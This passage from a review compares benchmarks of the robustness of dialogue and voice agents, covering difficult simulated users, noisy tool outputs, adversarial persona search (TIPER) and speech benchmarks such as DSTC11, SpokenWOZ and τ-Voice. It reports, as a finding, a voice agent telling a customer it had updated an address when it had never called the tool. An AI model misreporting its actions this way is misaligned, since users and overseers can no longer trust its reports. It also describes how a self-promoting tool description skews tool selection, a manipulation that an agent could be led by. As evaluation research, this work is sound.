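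Scoring also adds some noise. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried to repair failed calls automatically on three other models, and found that 11 of the 13 remaining failures were differences in format or wording, such as "regular season" for "regular_season". An earlier study by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, which Zhou and colleagues cite, found losses of 13 to 19 percent from rephrased requests and changed sets of tools, with many of the errors in parameter values. How strictly a benchmark compares those values can therefore affect the score as much as the rewording does.

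Wording has a much larger effect when similar tools compete. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) paired identical tools and added a sentence to one tool's description calling it the most effective function for the purpose. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. This is a bias, but not an error here, since either tool would have done the job.

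In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou and colleagues added a near-copy of the correct tool, gave the tools misleading text about cost or speed, and had the user ask for the cheapest or fastest option. Accuracy fell by 32 to 51 points. The most common mistake was picking a tool whose name suggested a low price even though its description listed a higher cost. Accuracy fell most when the correct tool had an abbreviated name, for example `mut_type.find` next to a rival called `mutation_type.find`.

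## What happens when users are uncooperative or tools return bad data?

The tests covered so far replay recorded conversations. That works for a tracker, whose output the user never sees, but not for an agent that decides what to say next. Suppose the clerk in a recording asked "What day would you like to travel?" and the user answered "Friday". If the agent under test asks how many people are travelling, the recording still supplies "Friday". A tester can put the clerk's original words back before each turn, but then the agent's mistakes don't affect the rest of the conversation. The test can't show whether the agent notices an error, the user loses patience, or the final booking is right.

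τ-bench avoids this problem because the language model that plays its user responds to what the agent has just done. Later versions keep this design. In τ²-bench (2025) the user can call tools too, for example to check a setting on their own phone. τ³-bench adds banking, and τ-Voice adds speech.

### Succeeding every time

A simulated user words things differently on each run, so an agent may solve a task once and fail it on the next attempt. That is why τ-bench uses pass^k, the chance of success in all k attempts. The table below averages it over four tasks, which two agents each try four times:

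| Agent | Successes on each task | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

Both agents succeed 75 percent of the time, but agent A fails on only one of the four tasks, so a company could give that task to its staff and use the agent for the other three. Agent B can fail on any of the tasks, so any customer might be affected.

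### Four kinds of difficult user

Users in τ-bench are cooperative by default. Shim and colleagues gave simulated users four difficult behaviours drawn from marketing research and logs of real chatbot conversations.

| Behaviour | What the user does | How the simulator produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable service | Asks for something the tools cannot do | A language model adds three impossible requests to the user's goal |
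| Tangential | Chats about unrelated things and complains if the agent ignores them | A language model writes remarks to suit a randomly chosen personality |
| Impatience | Insults, threatens or hurries the agent | Failures and delays make an outburst more and more likely, and the user stays cynical afterwards |
| Incomplete utterance | Sends a very short or unfinished message | A language model shortens the message, or a program cuts it off at a random point |

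A difficult user could also make a task impossible, for example by never saying how many people are travelling. To prevent this, the simulator splits the user's goal into separate facts and uses a dialogue state tracker to record which ones the user has passed on. If the user tries to leave early, the simulator first delivers the missing facts. When it cuts a message short, it counts the lost facts as unsent. It also stops the user from leaving while the agent still has something to do or is waiting for confirmation. GPT-4o-mini then checks each conversation, and the researchers rerun any in which the agent never received all the facts.

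Shim and colleagues left out eight τ-bench tasks whose correct outcome is a transfer to a human. Agents transferred difficult users far too often, and on those eight tasks an agent that gave up and transferred the user would have received full credit.

The five models tested were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and two Qwen3 models, all from April 2025, and Llama 3.1 70B from July 2024. The first row below gives success rates, and the others give the points lost.

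| User | MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini | MultiWOZ, average of five | τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini | τ-bench, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 92.7 | 61.0 | 45.5 | 29.7 |
| Unavailable service | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Tangential | 3.4 | 14.4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Impatience | 2.0 | 5.9 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Incomplete utterance | 4.5 | 11.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

Tangential chat does the most harm on average. Agents that had to keep up a side conversation more often failed to make any booking. GPT-4.1-nano tended to ignore the chat, which drew complaints, and it then ran out of the 30 steps the test allows. Impatience also used up steps, because every model apologised far more often to angry users and each apology took a step. A company without a step limit might see smaller losses from both behaviours.

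Incomplete user messages hurt performance much more on MultiWOZ than on τ-bench, probably because the test environments provide tool documentation differently. τ-bench puts the full documentation in the agent's prompt, while agents in the MultiWOZ version have to look it up. When users were terse, the MultiWOZ agents tended to invent tool parameters instead of checking the documentation.

#### Two behaviours at once

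Shim and colleagues also combined the behaviours in pairs, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. The "sum" columns add up the losses from each behaviour on its own.

| Pair | MultiWOZ, points lost | Sum | τ-bench, points lost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangential, incomplete | 16.6 | 7.9 | 10.9 | 6.1 |
| Incomplete, unavailable | 14.6 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Impatient, incomplete | 12.6 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
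| Impatient, unavailable | 10.4 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Impatient, tangential | 9.8 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Tangential, unavailable | 6.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 9.8 |

On MultiWOZ, five of the six pairs of user behaviours lowered the score by about twice the sum of their separate losses. In the slot-filling tests with mixed noise, by contrast, multiplying the separate losses came close to the combined loss. The MultiWOZ results suggest that testing one behaviour at a time is a poor way to predict how an agent will perform with a user who is both terse and angry. The separate losses are imprecise, though, because with 89 MultiWOZ scenarios the margin of error on a score near 93 percent is roughly 3 to 5 points, as large as the losses themselves.

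Training on difficult users helped, though the same simulator produced the training and test conversations. After training only on cooperative conversations, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, succeeded with 91.6 percent of cooperative users but 61.2 percent of users who asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult users to the training data raised success with users who asked for unavailable services to 85.7 percent and did not lower success with cooperative users.

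#### The same behaviours on agents from 2026

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, reran the four behaviours on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both from 2026. They used three domains of τ³-bench and the delivery tasks of VitaBench, a 2025 benchmark that also covers in-store services and travel. Nearly half of the 32 comparisons show no loss. With tangential chat, GPT-5.4's score fell by 14.2 points in telecom and rose by 6.2 points in retail. Swings of several points are unsurprising because each domain has only 40 to 54 test tasks. Still, the behaviours that lowered the 2025 models' scores do not reliably lower the scores of these newer models.

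### Is bad data from tools worse than a confusing user?

An agent depends on its tools as well as on its user. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, disturbed both in the same tasks. Their examples involve a traveller who asks how many suitcases a reservation allows:

| Source | Noise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguous | Doesn't mention the reservation |
| User | Inconsistent | Thinks the answer is "either one or three" |
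| User | Redundant | Asks the same question three times |
| User | Topic drift | Also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| User | Boundary probing | Asks how to avoid the fee for an extra case |
| Tool | Execution failure | The reservation system returns a server error |
| Tool | Incomplete | The record lacks the cabin class |
| Tool | Erroneous | The record says three bags in first class, when the truth is one in economy |
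| Tool | Misleading | A note says that passengers on similar routes often bring extra bags free |
| Tool | Redundant | The record includes timestamps and log numbers |

A language model inserts the noise by rewriting a user's message or a tool's output before it reaches the agent. Wang and colleagues repeatedly revised this model's instructions to lower a reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable (they give OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, as an example of a reference agent). They then used the final instructions unchanged for every agent. The tests cover a quarter of the tasks in τ²-bench and VitaBench, with four attempts per task.

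| Model | Released | τ²-bench, clean | Tool noise | User noise | VitaBench, clean | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 81 | 61 | 72 | 53 | 45 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Sep 2025 | 73 | 57 | 65 | 51 | 41 | 41 |
| GLM-4.6, reasoning | Sep 2025 | 75 | 56 | 68 | 49 | 40 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Max, reasoning | Sep 2025 | 87 | 56 | 78 | 47 | 34 | 40 |
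| o3 | Apr 2025 | 70 | 57 | 68 | 50 | 46 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 56 | 30 | 50 | 41 | 31 | 33 |
| Average of all 25 configurations | – | 63.6 | 41.8 | 56.5 | 41.4 | 31.8 | 33.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that tool noise hurts agents' performance more than user noise does, but the evidence comes mostly from τ²-bench. In that benchmark, agents lose an average of 21.8 points from tool noise and 7.2 from user noise, and all 25 configurations lose more from tool noise. In VitaBench, the losses are 9.6 and 7.9 points, and only 14 of the 25 configurations lose more from tool noise.

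Some of the more detailed results should be read with caution. For airline tasks, the breakdowns by noise type contain nearly the same numbers for user noise and tool noise under different labels, which looks like a mix-up. Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models are less robust in most scenarios, but in the overall scores they lose a smaller share of their score than other models on both τ²-bench and VitaBench. They lose a larger share only on search questions, which have no user.

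#### Does the simulated user explain the difference?

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage from tool noise. In their introduction they suggest that the user simulator varies too much and is hard to control. Later they argue that an agent can guess what an unclear sentence means, but not facts that only the tool can supply.

Variation alone is an unlikely cause. It would make scores differ more from run to run, but in τ²-bench the average standard deviation is about 2 points whether the user is noisy, the tools are noisy or neither is. Poor control is more plausible, since a language model may play a confusing user half-heartedly or clear up the confusion as soon as the agent asks. Shim and colleagues found an effect of this kind on MultiWOZ, where pairs of behaviours lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by an average of 5.2 points when the simulator was only told to be difficult,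 and by 11.8 points when it also had the extra modules.

But VitaBench has a simulated user too, and user noise costs about as many points there as in τ²-bench. The loss that changes most is the one from tool noise, which is more than twice as large in τ²-bench. A badly controlled user can't account for that. (It could still account for part of the difference, because as a share of the clean score user noise costs 11 percent in τ²-bench and 19 percent in VitaBench.)

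A more basic problem is that there is no common unit for comparing user noise, such as ambiguous requests, with tool noise, such as server errors. A finding that agents are "more sensitive" to one kind therefore depends on how much of each the testers added. Some of the tool noise may also be unfair. An agent has little reason to doubt an official record that wrongly lists three bags, and it has no legitimate way to solve the task unless a second query returns the right number.

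If the noise had been fitted to the weaknesses of o3, the reference agent used in tuning, o3 should have lost the most points. It lost 13 points to tool noise in τ²-bench, well below the average loss, so the tuning does not seem to have put it at a disadvantage.

#### A test in which faults do little harm

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found the opposite order. They treat robustness as one part of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety, and describe a robust system as one that degrades gracefully instead of failing abruptly when conditions change. Their measure is the share of clean accuracy that an agent keeps:

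R = min( accuracy under perturbation / clean accuracy, 1 )

An agent that drops from 80 to 60 percent under perturbation scores 0.75. Because the ratio is capped, an agent gets no credit for doing better under perturbation. Rabanser and colleagues compute the ratio separately for three kinds of change: reworded instructions, tool faults, and format changes such as reordered fields or renamed parameters.

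One study tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. An earlier audit had found errors in the other 24 airline tasks. Most models scored close to 1 under tool faults and format changes. Scores varied much more between models when the instructions were reworded, and the latest models generally improved only modestly.

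The amount and kind of tool noise probably explain much of the conflict with AgentNoiseBench. Rabanser and colleagues injected tool-call and authentication failures at random with a probability of 20 percent, and did not tune them to do damage. If each attempt fails independently one time in five, three attempts in a row fail less than 1 percent of the time, so an agent that retries will nearly always succeed. Rabanser and colleagues say that their perturbations cover only some of the changes an agent meets in practice.

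The results for users are harder to reconcile. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings and had to preserve the original meaning, so they should disrupt models less than the contradictions in AgentNoiseBench. Perhaps some models are sensitive to the exact wording of an instruction, largely regardless of how confusing it is. With 26 airline tasks, a few unlucky rewordings could also noticeably change a model's score.

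### Searching for the user an agent cannot handle

Shim and colleagues chose their behaviours before testing any agent. Xie and colleagues instead built TIPER, a program that searches for the behaviour that makes a particular agent fail. It searches over personas, written instructions that tell the simulated user how to behave but contain no names, dates or other details of a task. The aim is to find the persona p that solves:

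maximise R(p) = (1/N) × Σ [ Jᵢ(p₀) − Jᵢ(p) ], subject to ρ(p) ≥ 1 − ε

Here Jᵢ(p) is the agent's expected score on task i with persona p, counting only valid conversations, and p₀ is the benchmark's default user. ρ(p) is the share of conversations in which the simulated user keeps to the assigned goal and facts, and ε is the share of violations the search tolerates. Without this constraint, the easiest way for the search to make an agent fail would be to simulate a customer who gives a false account number.

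In a typical run, the search repeats these steps 15 times:

1. The agent talks to users with the current persona on ten tasks, twice each.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the conversations, looks for the moments when the agent recovered, and rewrites about half of the persona to prevent this.
3. Text checks reject personas that are unnatural, tied to one task, nearly identical to earlier ones, or that tell the user to lie or refuse to cooperate.
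4. If the new persona lowers the agent's score, the program tries it on a second set of 20 to 30 tasks. Two language models examine the failed conversations, and the program rejects the persona if the user broke the rules in more than 5 percent of them.
5. The program keeps up to three personas that cause different failures.

For the last step, suppose an agent scores 0, 1 and 1 on three tasks with persona A, and 1, 0 and 1 with persona B. The search keeps both personas because each causes a failure that the other doesn't. It discards any persona with which the agent scores 1 on all three tasks.

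Finally, Xie and colleagues take the persona with the lowest average score and test it on 40 to 57 new tasks, running each task three times. They exclude any conversation in which the simulated user broke the rules.

#### Are the tasks still fair?

Judges found a simulator error serious enough to affect the task in at most 2.5 percent of failed conversations with TIPER's simulated users, but they were told to treat a false alarm as much worse than a miss and to approve anything doubtful. More reassuringly, human reviewers checked 150 failures that the judges had accepted and found that the task was valid in 148 and the agent had made an identifiable mistake in 143.

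Some valid personas still come close to misleading the agent. The customer service rules allow users to hold wrong beliefs about the cause of their problem, as real customers often do. On coding tasks, the instructions to the persona writer go further, suggesting a user who confirms an incorrect understanding. Whether an agent should recover from that is debatable.

#### What the search found

Xie and colleagues ran a separate search for each of seven agents, all built on models from 2026. The results for the two customer-service domains are:

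| Agent | Telecom, default user | Telecom, TIPER user | Delivery, default user | Delivery, TIPER user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.8 | 44.4 | 64.2 | 39.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.1 | 69.8 | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.7 | 77.7 | 68.3 | 46.7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 90.1 | 53.1 | 60.0 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.4 | 54.9 | 70.0 | 45.8 |
| Muse Glimmer | 80.9 | 49.4 | 54.2 | 28.3 |

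In telecom the losses range from 13.0 to 39.5 points, and all seven are larger than chance would explain. In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues tested the other τ³-bench domains only with GPT-5.4. It lost 10.0 points in airline, 6.8 in retail and 5.8 in banking, but all three 95 percent confidence intervals include zero.

Consistency suffered even more than the average. GPT-5.4 solved 70.4 percent of telecom tasks in all three attempts with the default user, and 35.2 percent with TIPER's. (Xie and colleagues call this pass^3, which agrees with τ-bench's measure for three attempts. Their pass^1 and pass^2 are different, because they count tasks with *at least* one or two successes out of three. A task with two successes counts fully towards their pass^2, but τ-bench's formula gives it one third.)

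The users who caused GPT-5.4 to fail were less dramatic than the angry and talkative ones from 2025. Xie and colleagues compared 139 failures with successful conversations on the same tasks. In τ³-bench, the most common behaviours were giving little information, adding requests one at a time, and asking for a single step at a time. In VitaBench, adding requests one at a time made up more than half of the labels. Agents facing such users often failed to list all the options or wrongly assumed that a tool was unavailable. When users gave little information, agents tended to accept their claims without checking them.

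#### How a search differs from a fixed test set

TIPER searches for the user each agent handles worst, so its scores are harder to compare across agents than scores on a fixed test set, where every agent faces the same difficulties. In telecom, DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 13.0 points and Qwen3.7-Plus lost 39.5, but this doesn't prove that DeepSeek's model is three times as robust, since the search may have found a more damaging persona for Qwen's. The loss shows how badly an agent can do with the kind of user the search found, not how often it would fail with ordinary customers. A longer search might also find a user who causes a larger loss.

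In 2019, Einolghozati and colleagues selected paraphrases on which a model had changed its answer, so a low score on them was partly a result of the selection. TIPER instead finds a persona on one set of tasks and measures its effect on another, so the measured loss has to come from behaviour that also lowers performance on new tasks.

AgentNoiseBench falls between the two designs because it tuned its noise against one agent and then used it on all. That keeps the scores comparable, but a fixed test can become less effective as agents change, as the four behaviours of 2025 partly have. A search can be rerun for each new model, though Xie and colleagues estimate that their 12 main settings with GPT-5.4 cost $1,500 to $2,500.

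The search can also overfit to the simulator. Xie and colleagues found personas with GPT-5.4 playing the user, then gave the same persona text to two other models, leaving the agent unchanged. In telecom, the loss shrank from 25.3 points to 4.3 with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the user and 4.9 with Claude Sonnet 5. In delivery, it fell from 25.0 to 12.5 and 5.8, respectively. Much of the difficulty therefore came from how GPT-5.4 played the personas, and the written persona alone would poorly predict how the agent handles a real customer with the same habits.

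## How do speech recognition errors and live audio change the results?

Nearly all the trackers and agents discussed so far worked from text. Speech adds misheard words, accents, noise and turn-taking. Benchmarks from 2021 to 2026 show large drops in performance when speech replaces typing. Misheard words explain only part of these drops, and very little in one early test.

### One wrong word in twenty

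Suppose a traveller says, "Hi there, I would like to go to Cambridge on Friday and I need train tickets for fifteen people, please." Two recognisers transcribe these twenty words:

| Recogniser | Mistakes | Word error rate | Destination | Day | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "fifty" for "fifteen" | 5% | Cambridge | Friday | 50 |
| B | "their" for "there", "an" for "and", "ticket" for "tickets", "peas" for "please" | 20% | Cambridge | Friday | 15 |

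Recogniser A makes a quarter as many mistakes as Recogniser B, but B's transcript leads to the right booking, while A's gets the number wrong and leads the system to book 35 seats too many. Joint goal accuracy (JGA) with Recogniser A is 0 until someone corrects the number.

*Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two numbers in an example about a parcel going to fifteen Oak Street. An assistant that hears "fifty" and acts at once sends the parcel to the wrong address. One that first asks for the number again sends it to the right address, but the user has to answer another question.

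A low error rate also adds up over a booking. If each word has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and the dialogue state contains ten words, the whole state is right about 60 percent of the time. States that contain names are probably right less often, because recognisers frequently get names wrong.

### Ways to put speech into a test

| Method | Accent | Pauses and interruptions | Self-corrections |
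|---|---|---|---|
| Write misheard words into the text | None | None | Only if the tester adds them |
| Pass synthetic speech through a recogniser | That of the synthetic voice | None | Only if the text contains them |
| Have people read or rephrase a script | Real | None, since they record one turn at a time | Few |
| Record conversations between people | Real | Real, but fixed | Real |
| Connect the agent to a simulated caller | Synthetic | Both sides can react | Only if the simulator produces them |

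LAUG and RADDLE use the second method. The first three methods let a tester compare the same sentence with and without speech errors, which is hard to do with spontaneous conversation. Recordings preserve how people talk, but the caller on a recording cannot respond to the system under test. In live audio the caller can respond, but so far the callers have been synthetic.

### DSTC10: recorded conversations about San Francisco

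For *How Robust R U?*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021) recorded 107 conversations between people playing tourists in San Francisco and people playing agents. The recordings total about four hours and cover hotels, restaurants and attractions. They became the validation set for a track of DSTC10, the tenth in a series of public dialogue competitions.

Systems receive a speech recogniser's transcript of the user's turns, with a word error rate of 24 percent. In one conversation, the recogniser turns "expensive price range" into "expensive pressure engine", which leaves the slot value "expensive" intact.

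The two tasks are dialogue state tracking and answering questions that the database doesn't cover, such as what a hotel charges for parking. In the second task, the system has to notice such a question, find the right entry in a collection of frequently asked questions, and answer from it.

Kim and colleagues tested TripPy, the tracker that mostly copies values from the conversation, after training it on MultiWOZ. Its JGA was 54.3 percent on MultiWOZ and 0.4 percent on the San Francisco recordings, or about 4 turns out of 936. F1 over the slot values gives a better idea of what went wrong:

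| Test data | F1 over slot values |
|---|---|
| MultiWOZ, typed | 90.8 |
| San Francisco, transcribed by people | 48.6 |
| San Francisco, recogniser for the user's turns | 43.2 |
| San Francisco, recogniser for both sides | 42.3 |

Recognition errors in the user's turns account for 5.4 of the 47.6 points lost. TripPy lost the other 42.2 points even on human transcripts of the speech. Kim and colleagues attribute that loss to the change from written to spoken language and the change of city, but their test does not separate the two. The new city's names probably explain a large part of the loss, since new names also lowered TripPy's score in CoCo, where the text was typed.

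Recognition errors mattered more in the second task. With human transcripts, a GPT-2 baseline scored an F1 of 0.92 at detecting questions that needed a lookup and ranked the right entry first 62 percent of the time. With the recogniser's transcripts of the user's turns, these figures fell to 0.77 and 44 percent. Detection improved when the system checked the recogniser's ten best guesses and treated the turn as needing a lookup if any of them seemed to need one.

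### DSTC11: one set of dialogues, typed and spoken

Soltau, Shafran and colleagues (2022) point out in *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)* that DSTC10's recognition error rate was well above what good recognisers achieved, and that its organisers released no audio for testing a better one. For DSTC11, Soltau's team made three spoken versions of MultiWOZ's test dialogues. A speech synthesiser read the user's turns in one version, crowd workers read them aloud in another, and crowd workers paraphrased them aloud in the third.

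They first had to replace the slot values, because trackers had memorised the old ones. Given "I want to go to New York", one tracker recorded Cambridge. The new values include cities from a list of 12,655 in the United States. With the new values, that tracker's JGA on typed text fell from 55.4 to 20.8 percent, and the JGA of D3ST-XXL, a tracker with 11 billion parameters, fell from 57.8 to 43.1 percent.

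Memorised values had also hidden the effect of mishearing. With the old values, a tracker scored 58.1 on text and 47.2 on speech, then recovered to 56.0 after training on transcripts of speech. A tracker that knows only a few destinations can guess Ely from almost any garbled version of it. With the new values, training on transcripts recovers much less:

| Input | D3ST-XXL trained on text | D3ST-XXL trained on transcripts of synthetic speech |
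|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 52.7 | 45.3 |
| Synthetic speech | 35.6 | 41.3 |
| People reading aloud | 32.3 | 35.5 |
| People rephrasing | 30.9 | 34.3 |

(These scores use Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI, and about 100 times the usual training data, with random names and times filled in.)

Whisper's word error rate is about 5 percent on the synthetic speech and 9 percent on people reading aloud. Even at the lower rate, the text-trained tracker loses 17 points. Many recognition errors are only differences in format, such as "three stars" for "3 stars", but others change a name, as when DSTC11's own recogniser transcribed the city of Moxee as "marcy".

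For a tracker trained on text, synthetic speech gives a fair estimate of how much spoken input lowers the score, since human readers lower it by only 3.3 points more. After training on synthetic speech, that gap grows to 5.8 points, because the tracker has partly learned the mistakes that Whisper makes with synthetic voices, much as BERT learned LAUG's noise. Soltau and colleagues conclude that synthetic speech cannot replace human speech in a test, although it helps somewhat for training.

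The human recordings may also be too easy. To remove bad audio, the organisers rejected recordings in which their recogniser missed too many words, and rejected paraphrases with a word error rate of 30 percent or more. Such a filter also removes some speakers whose accents the recogniser handles badly. The organisers add that the recordings contain fewer self-corrections than natural conversation.

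Six teams submitted eleven systems, all with a separate recogniser and tracker, and JGA ranged from 18.2 to 37.9 percent. According to *OLISIA* (2023), which describes one of these systems, teams could train the dialogue component only on MultiWOZ, so the scores don't show what the best tracker of the time could have done with more data.

#### Misheard words written by a language model

*Keyword-Aware ASR Error Augmentation for Robust Dialogue State Tracking* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-3.5 to add speech recognition errors to training text. (This is a different Lee from the one behind SGD-X.) The model adds errors to the whole sentence and then to the slot values, so "I am going to auburn" becomes "I am flowing to auburng".

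With a weak recogniser on DSTC11's audio, this training raised a small tracker's accuracy on names from 45.8 to 51.1 percent and its JGA from 29.9 to 32.4. Training on synthetic speech passed through a recogniser raised accuracy on names by only 0.6 points. The errors from synthetic speech sounded closer to the original words but changed only 39 percent of the names, while GPT-3.5 changed 95 percent. Exaggerated errors can therefore make good training data, but a test that used them would give a poor estimate of how often a system fails.

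### SpokenWOZ: 249 hours of phone calls

Si, Ma and colleagues (2023) built *SpokenWOZ* by paying 250 people in Canada, Singapore, China and South Africa to hold 5,700 phone conversations based on MultiWOZ's tasks and database. Annotators corrected the transcripts of the agents' turns but left the speech recogniser's output unchanged for the users' turns. The reported word error rate of 6.1 percent comes from the agents' turns, so the rate for the users' turns, which the tracker has to interpret, could be higher.

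The calls include two difficulties that typed corpora mostly lack. First, a caller may give a value in pieces, such as a 16-digit ID number spread over four turns, and correct part of it along the way. In one call, the correction "7 5 2 4" reaches the tracker as "7 5 to 4". Second, a caller may imply a value instead of stating it, for example by asking for a table for "me, my parents and my grandparents". The instructions asked users to express a fifth of such values indirectly.

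SPACE, a model pretrained on many dialogues, has a JGA of 57.5 percent on MultiWOZ and 22.7 percent on SpokenWOZ. Adding audio features to the transcript raised its SpokenWOZ score to 25.7 percent, the best in the paper. The best complete system fulfilled the user's request in 52.1 percent of dialogues. The 2023 version of ChatGPT, with no training on the task, tracked 13.8 percent of states correctly.

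Values given in pieces explain only a small part of SPACE's loss, since excluding them raises its JGA only from 22.7 to 27.0. Dialogue length may matter more. SpokenWOZ's calls average about 36 turns, compared with about 14 in MultiWOZ, and an uncorrected early mistake makes every later turn count as wrong under JGA.

Si and colleagues found that trackers that generate values handled misheard names better than trackers that copy them from the transcript. When the recogniser produced "lavelle lodge", TripPy copied it, while UBAR generated the hotel's real name, "lovell lodge". But the hotels are the same as in MultiWOZ, so this name may have been in UBAR's training data. The same tendency to replace names made DSTC11's tracker change New York to Cambridge. It is useful in a service with a fixed list of hotels but risky elsewhere.

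### τ-Voice: an agent on a live call

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) connects an agent to a simulated caller, and both can speak and listen at the same time (full-duplex). It reuses 278 tasks from τ²-bench (114 in retail, 114 in telecom and 50 in airlines), along with that benchmark's scoring method.

The program divides the call into steps of 0.2 seconds, and in each step both sides exchange 0.2 seconds of audio. GPT-4.1 writes the simulated caller's words, and a speech synthesiser voices them. The program's clock stops while GPT-4.1 generates the text, so the delay doesn't cause an unnatural silence in the call.

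In the clean condition, callers have American accents and never interrupt, though the audio still has telephone quality. The realistic condition adds the following:

| Difficulty | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| Accents | Uses synthetic voices with a range of accents |
| Background noise | Plays chatter or traffic, with about one sudden sound a minute, such as a barking dog |
| Poor line | Drops about 2 percent of the audio frames and muffles the voice at times |
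| Turn-taking | Coughs, says "hold on" to someone else, murmurs "mm-hmm", and interrupts when a language model decides to |

Ray and colleagues tested voice models that OpenAI, xAI and Google released between December 2025 and February 2026. The table shows the percentage of tasks they completed with clean audio (before the slash) and realistic audio (after it).

| Domain | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | OpenAI, voice | xAI, voice | Google, voice |
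|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81 | 76 | 71 / 45 | 48 / 39 | 45 / 30 |
| Airline | 83 | 53 | 48 / 40 | 46 / 36 | 28 / 30 |
| Telecom | 90 | 34 | 28 / 21 | 58 / 40 | 20 / 18 |
| Average | 85 | 54 | 49 / 35 | 51 / 38 | 31 / 26 |

The paper's headline comparison is with GPT-5, which the best voice model trails by 34 points even with clean audio. GPT-5 is a different model that can reason at length before it answers, so the gap does not measure the effect of speech. The best voice model comes within 3 points of GPT-4.1, which has no such reasoning step, and xAI's voice model beats GPT-4.1 by 24 points in telecom. Because no model was tested in both text and voice, it is safer to compare clean audio with realistic audio. Voice models score 5 to 14 points lower on average when the audio is realistic.

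#### Accents, noise or interruptions?

On the retail tasks, Ray and colleagues also added the difficulties separately. "Noise" here includes the poor line.

| Condition | OpenAI | xAI | Google | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71 | 48 | 45 | 55 |
| Noise | 67 | 46 | 40 | 51 |
| Accents | 60 | 30 | 44 | 44 |
| Turn-taking | 57 | 52 | 33 | 47 |
| All three | 45 | 39 | 30 | 38 |

Noise lowers scores the least on average. Accents lower xAI's score by 18 points and Google's by 1, so a caller with a non-American accent could get much worse service from one company than from another. But the accents are synthetic, and Ray and colleagues call this result indicative. A score near 50 percent on 114 tasks also has a margin of error of about 9 points, enough to explain xAI's apparent gain from interruptions.

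Each voice model fails in a different way. OpenAI's responds to every turn, but it ignores only 6 percent of the sounds it should ignore, such as a cough or an aside. xAI's ignores 57 percent of them but interrupts the caller 84 times per 100 turns. Google's doesn't respond to nearly a third of the caller's turns. In one call, the caller says "Give me a moment" to someone else, and Google's agent stops mid-sentence to reply, "Sure, take your time."

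#### Why the calls failed

Two raters examined 91 failed calls on tasks that text models had solved. In 43 of them, most voice models had failed the task even with clean audio. The agent made the first serious mistake in 34 of these, and the simulated caller did in the other 9. The agent's most common mistakes were logic errors (13), followed by transcription errors (10). In the other 48 calls, where the voice models mostly failed only with realistic audio, logic and transcription errors were equally common, at 16 each.

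Identifying the customer was the biggest obstacle. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and then could not open the account. Some failures were unrelated to hearing. One agent told the customer it had updated the shipping address when it had never called the tool.

These results already look dated. In *Joi-Bench-Task*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite the τ-bench voice leaderboard, where OpenAI's newer GPT-Live-1 completes 84.7 percent of the English tasks. They don't say whether the audio was clean or realistic, so the figure isn't directly comparable with either column.

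### What later voice benchmarks add

*EVA-Bench* (2026), from the software company ServiceNow, has 213 scenarios in three business domains and tests 12 systems. It checks each conversation for mistakes by the simulated caller and reruns any faulty conversation before scoring. τ-Voice checked only a sample of its failures for such mistakes.

EVA-Bench also repeats every scenario and scores accuracy and the caller's experience separately. No system scores above 0.5 on both. For the median system, the share of scenarios handled accurately at least once is 0.44 higher than the share handled accurately every time. Accents and noise lower scores by up to 0.31, depending on the system and metric.

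Joi-Bench-Task tests what happens when the caller speaks while the agent is working or reporting back. In some of its 140 cases, the caller makes five requests, and the tools take 5 to 60 seconds to return results. Before the last result arrives, the caller adds a request, withdraws one or asks for one result first. In other cases, the caller interrupts the agent's report of five items to pause it or ask a question. The simulator tracks tool activity and the audio played so far, so the interruption comes at the intended moment.

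The table shows some of the results, in percent. Each figure is based on 20 cases, so one case accounts for 5 percentage points in the first three columns.

| Agent | All results reported, no change | All results reported, request added | Priority result given first | Items omitted after a pause | Items omitted after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 90 | 55 | 80 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 85 | 75 | 95 | 8 | 61 |
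| GPT Realtime 2 | 85 | 65 | 10 | 78 | 80 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 80 | 50 | 35 | 6 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 60 | 50 | 75 | 43 | 66 |

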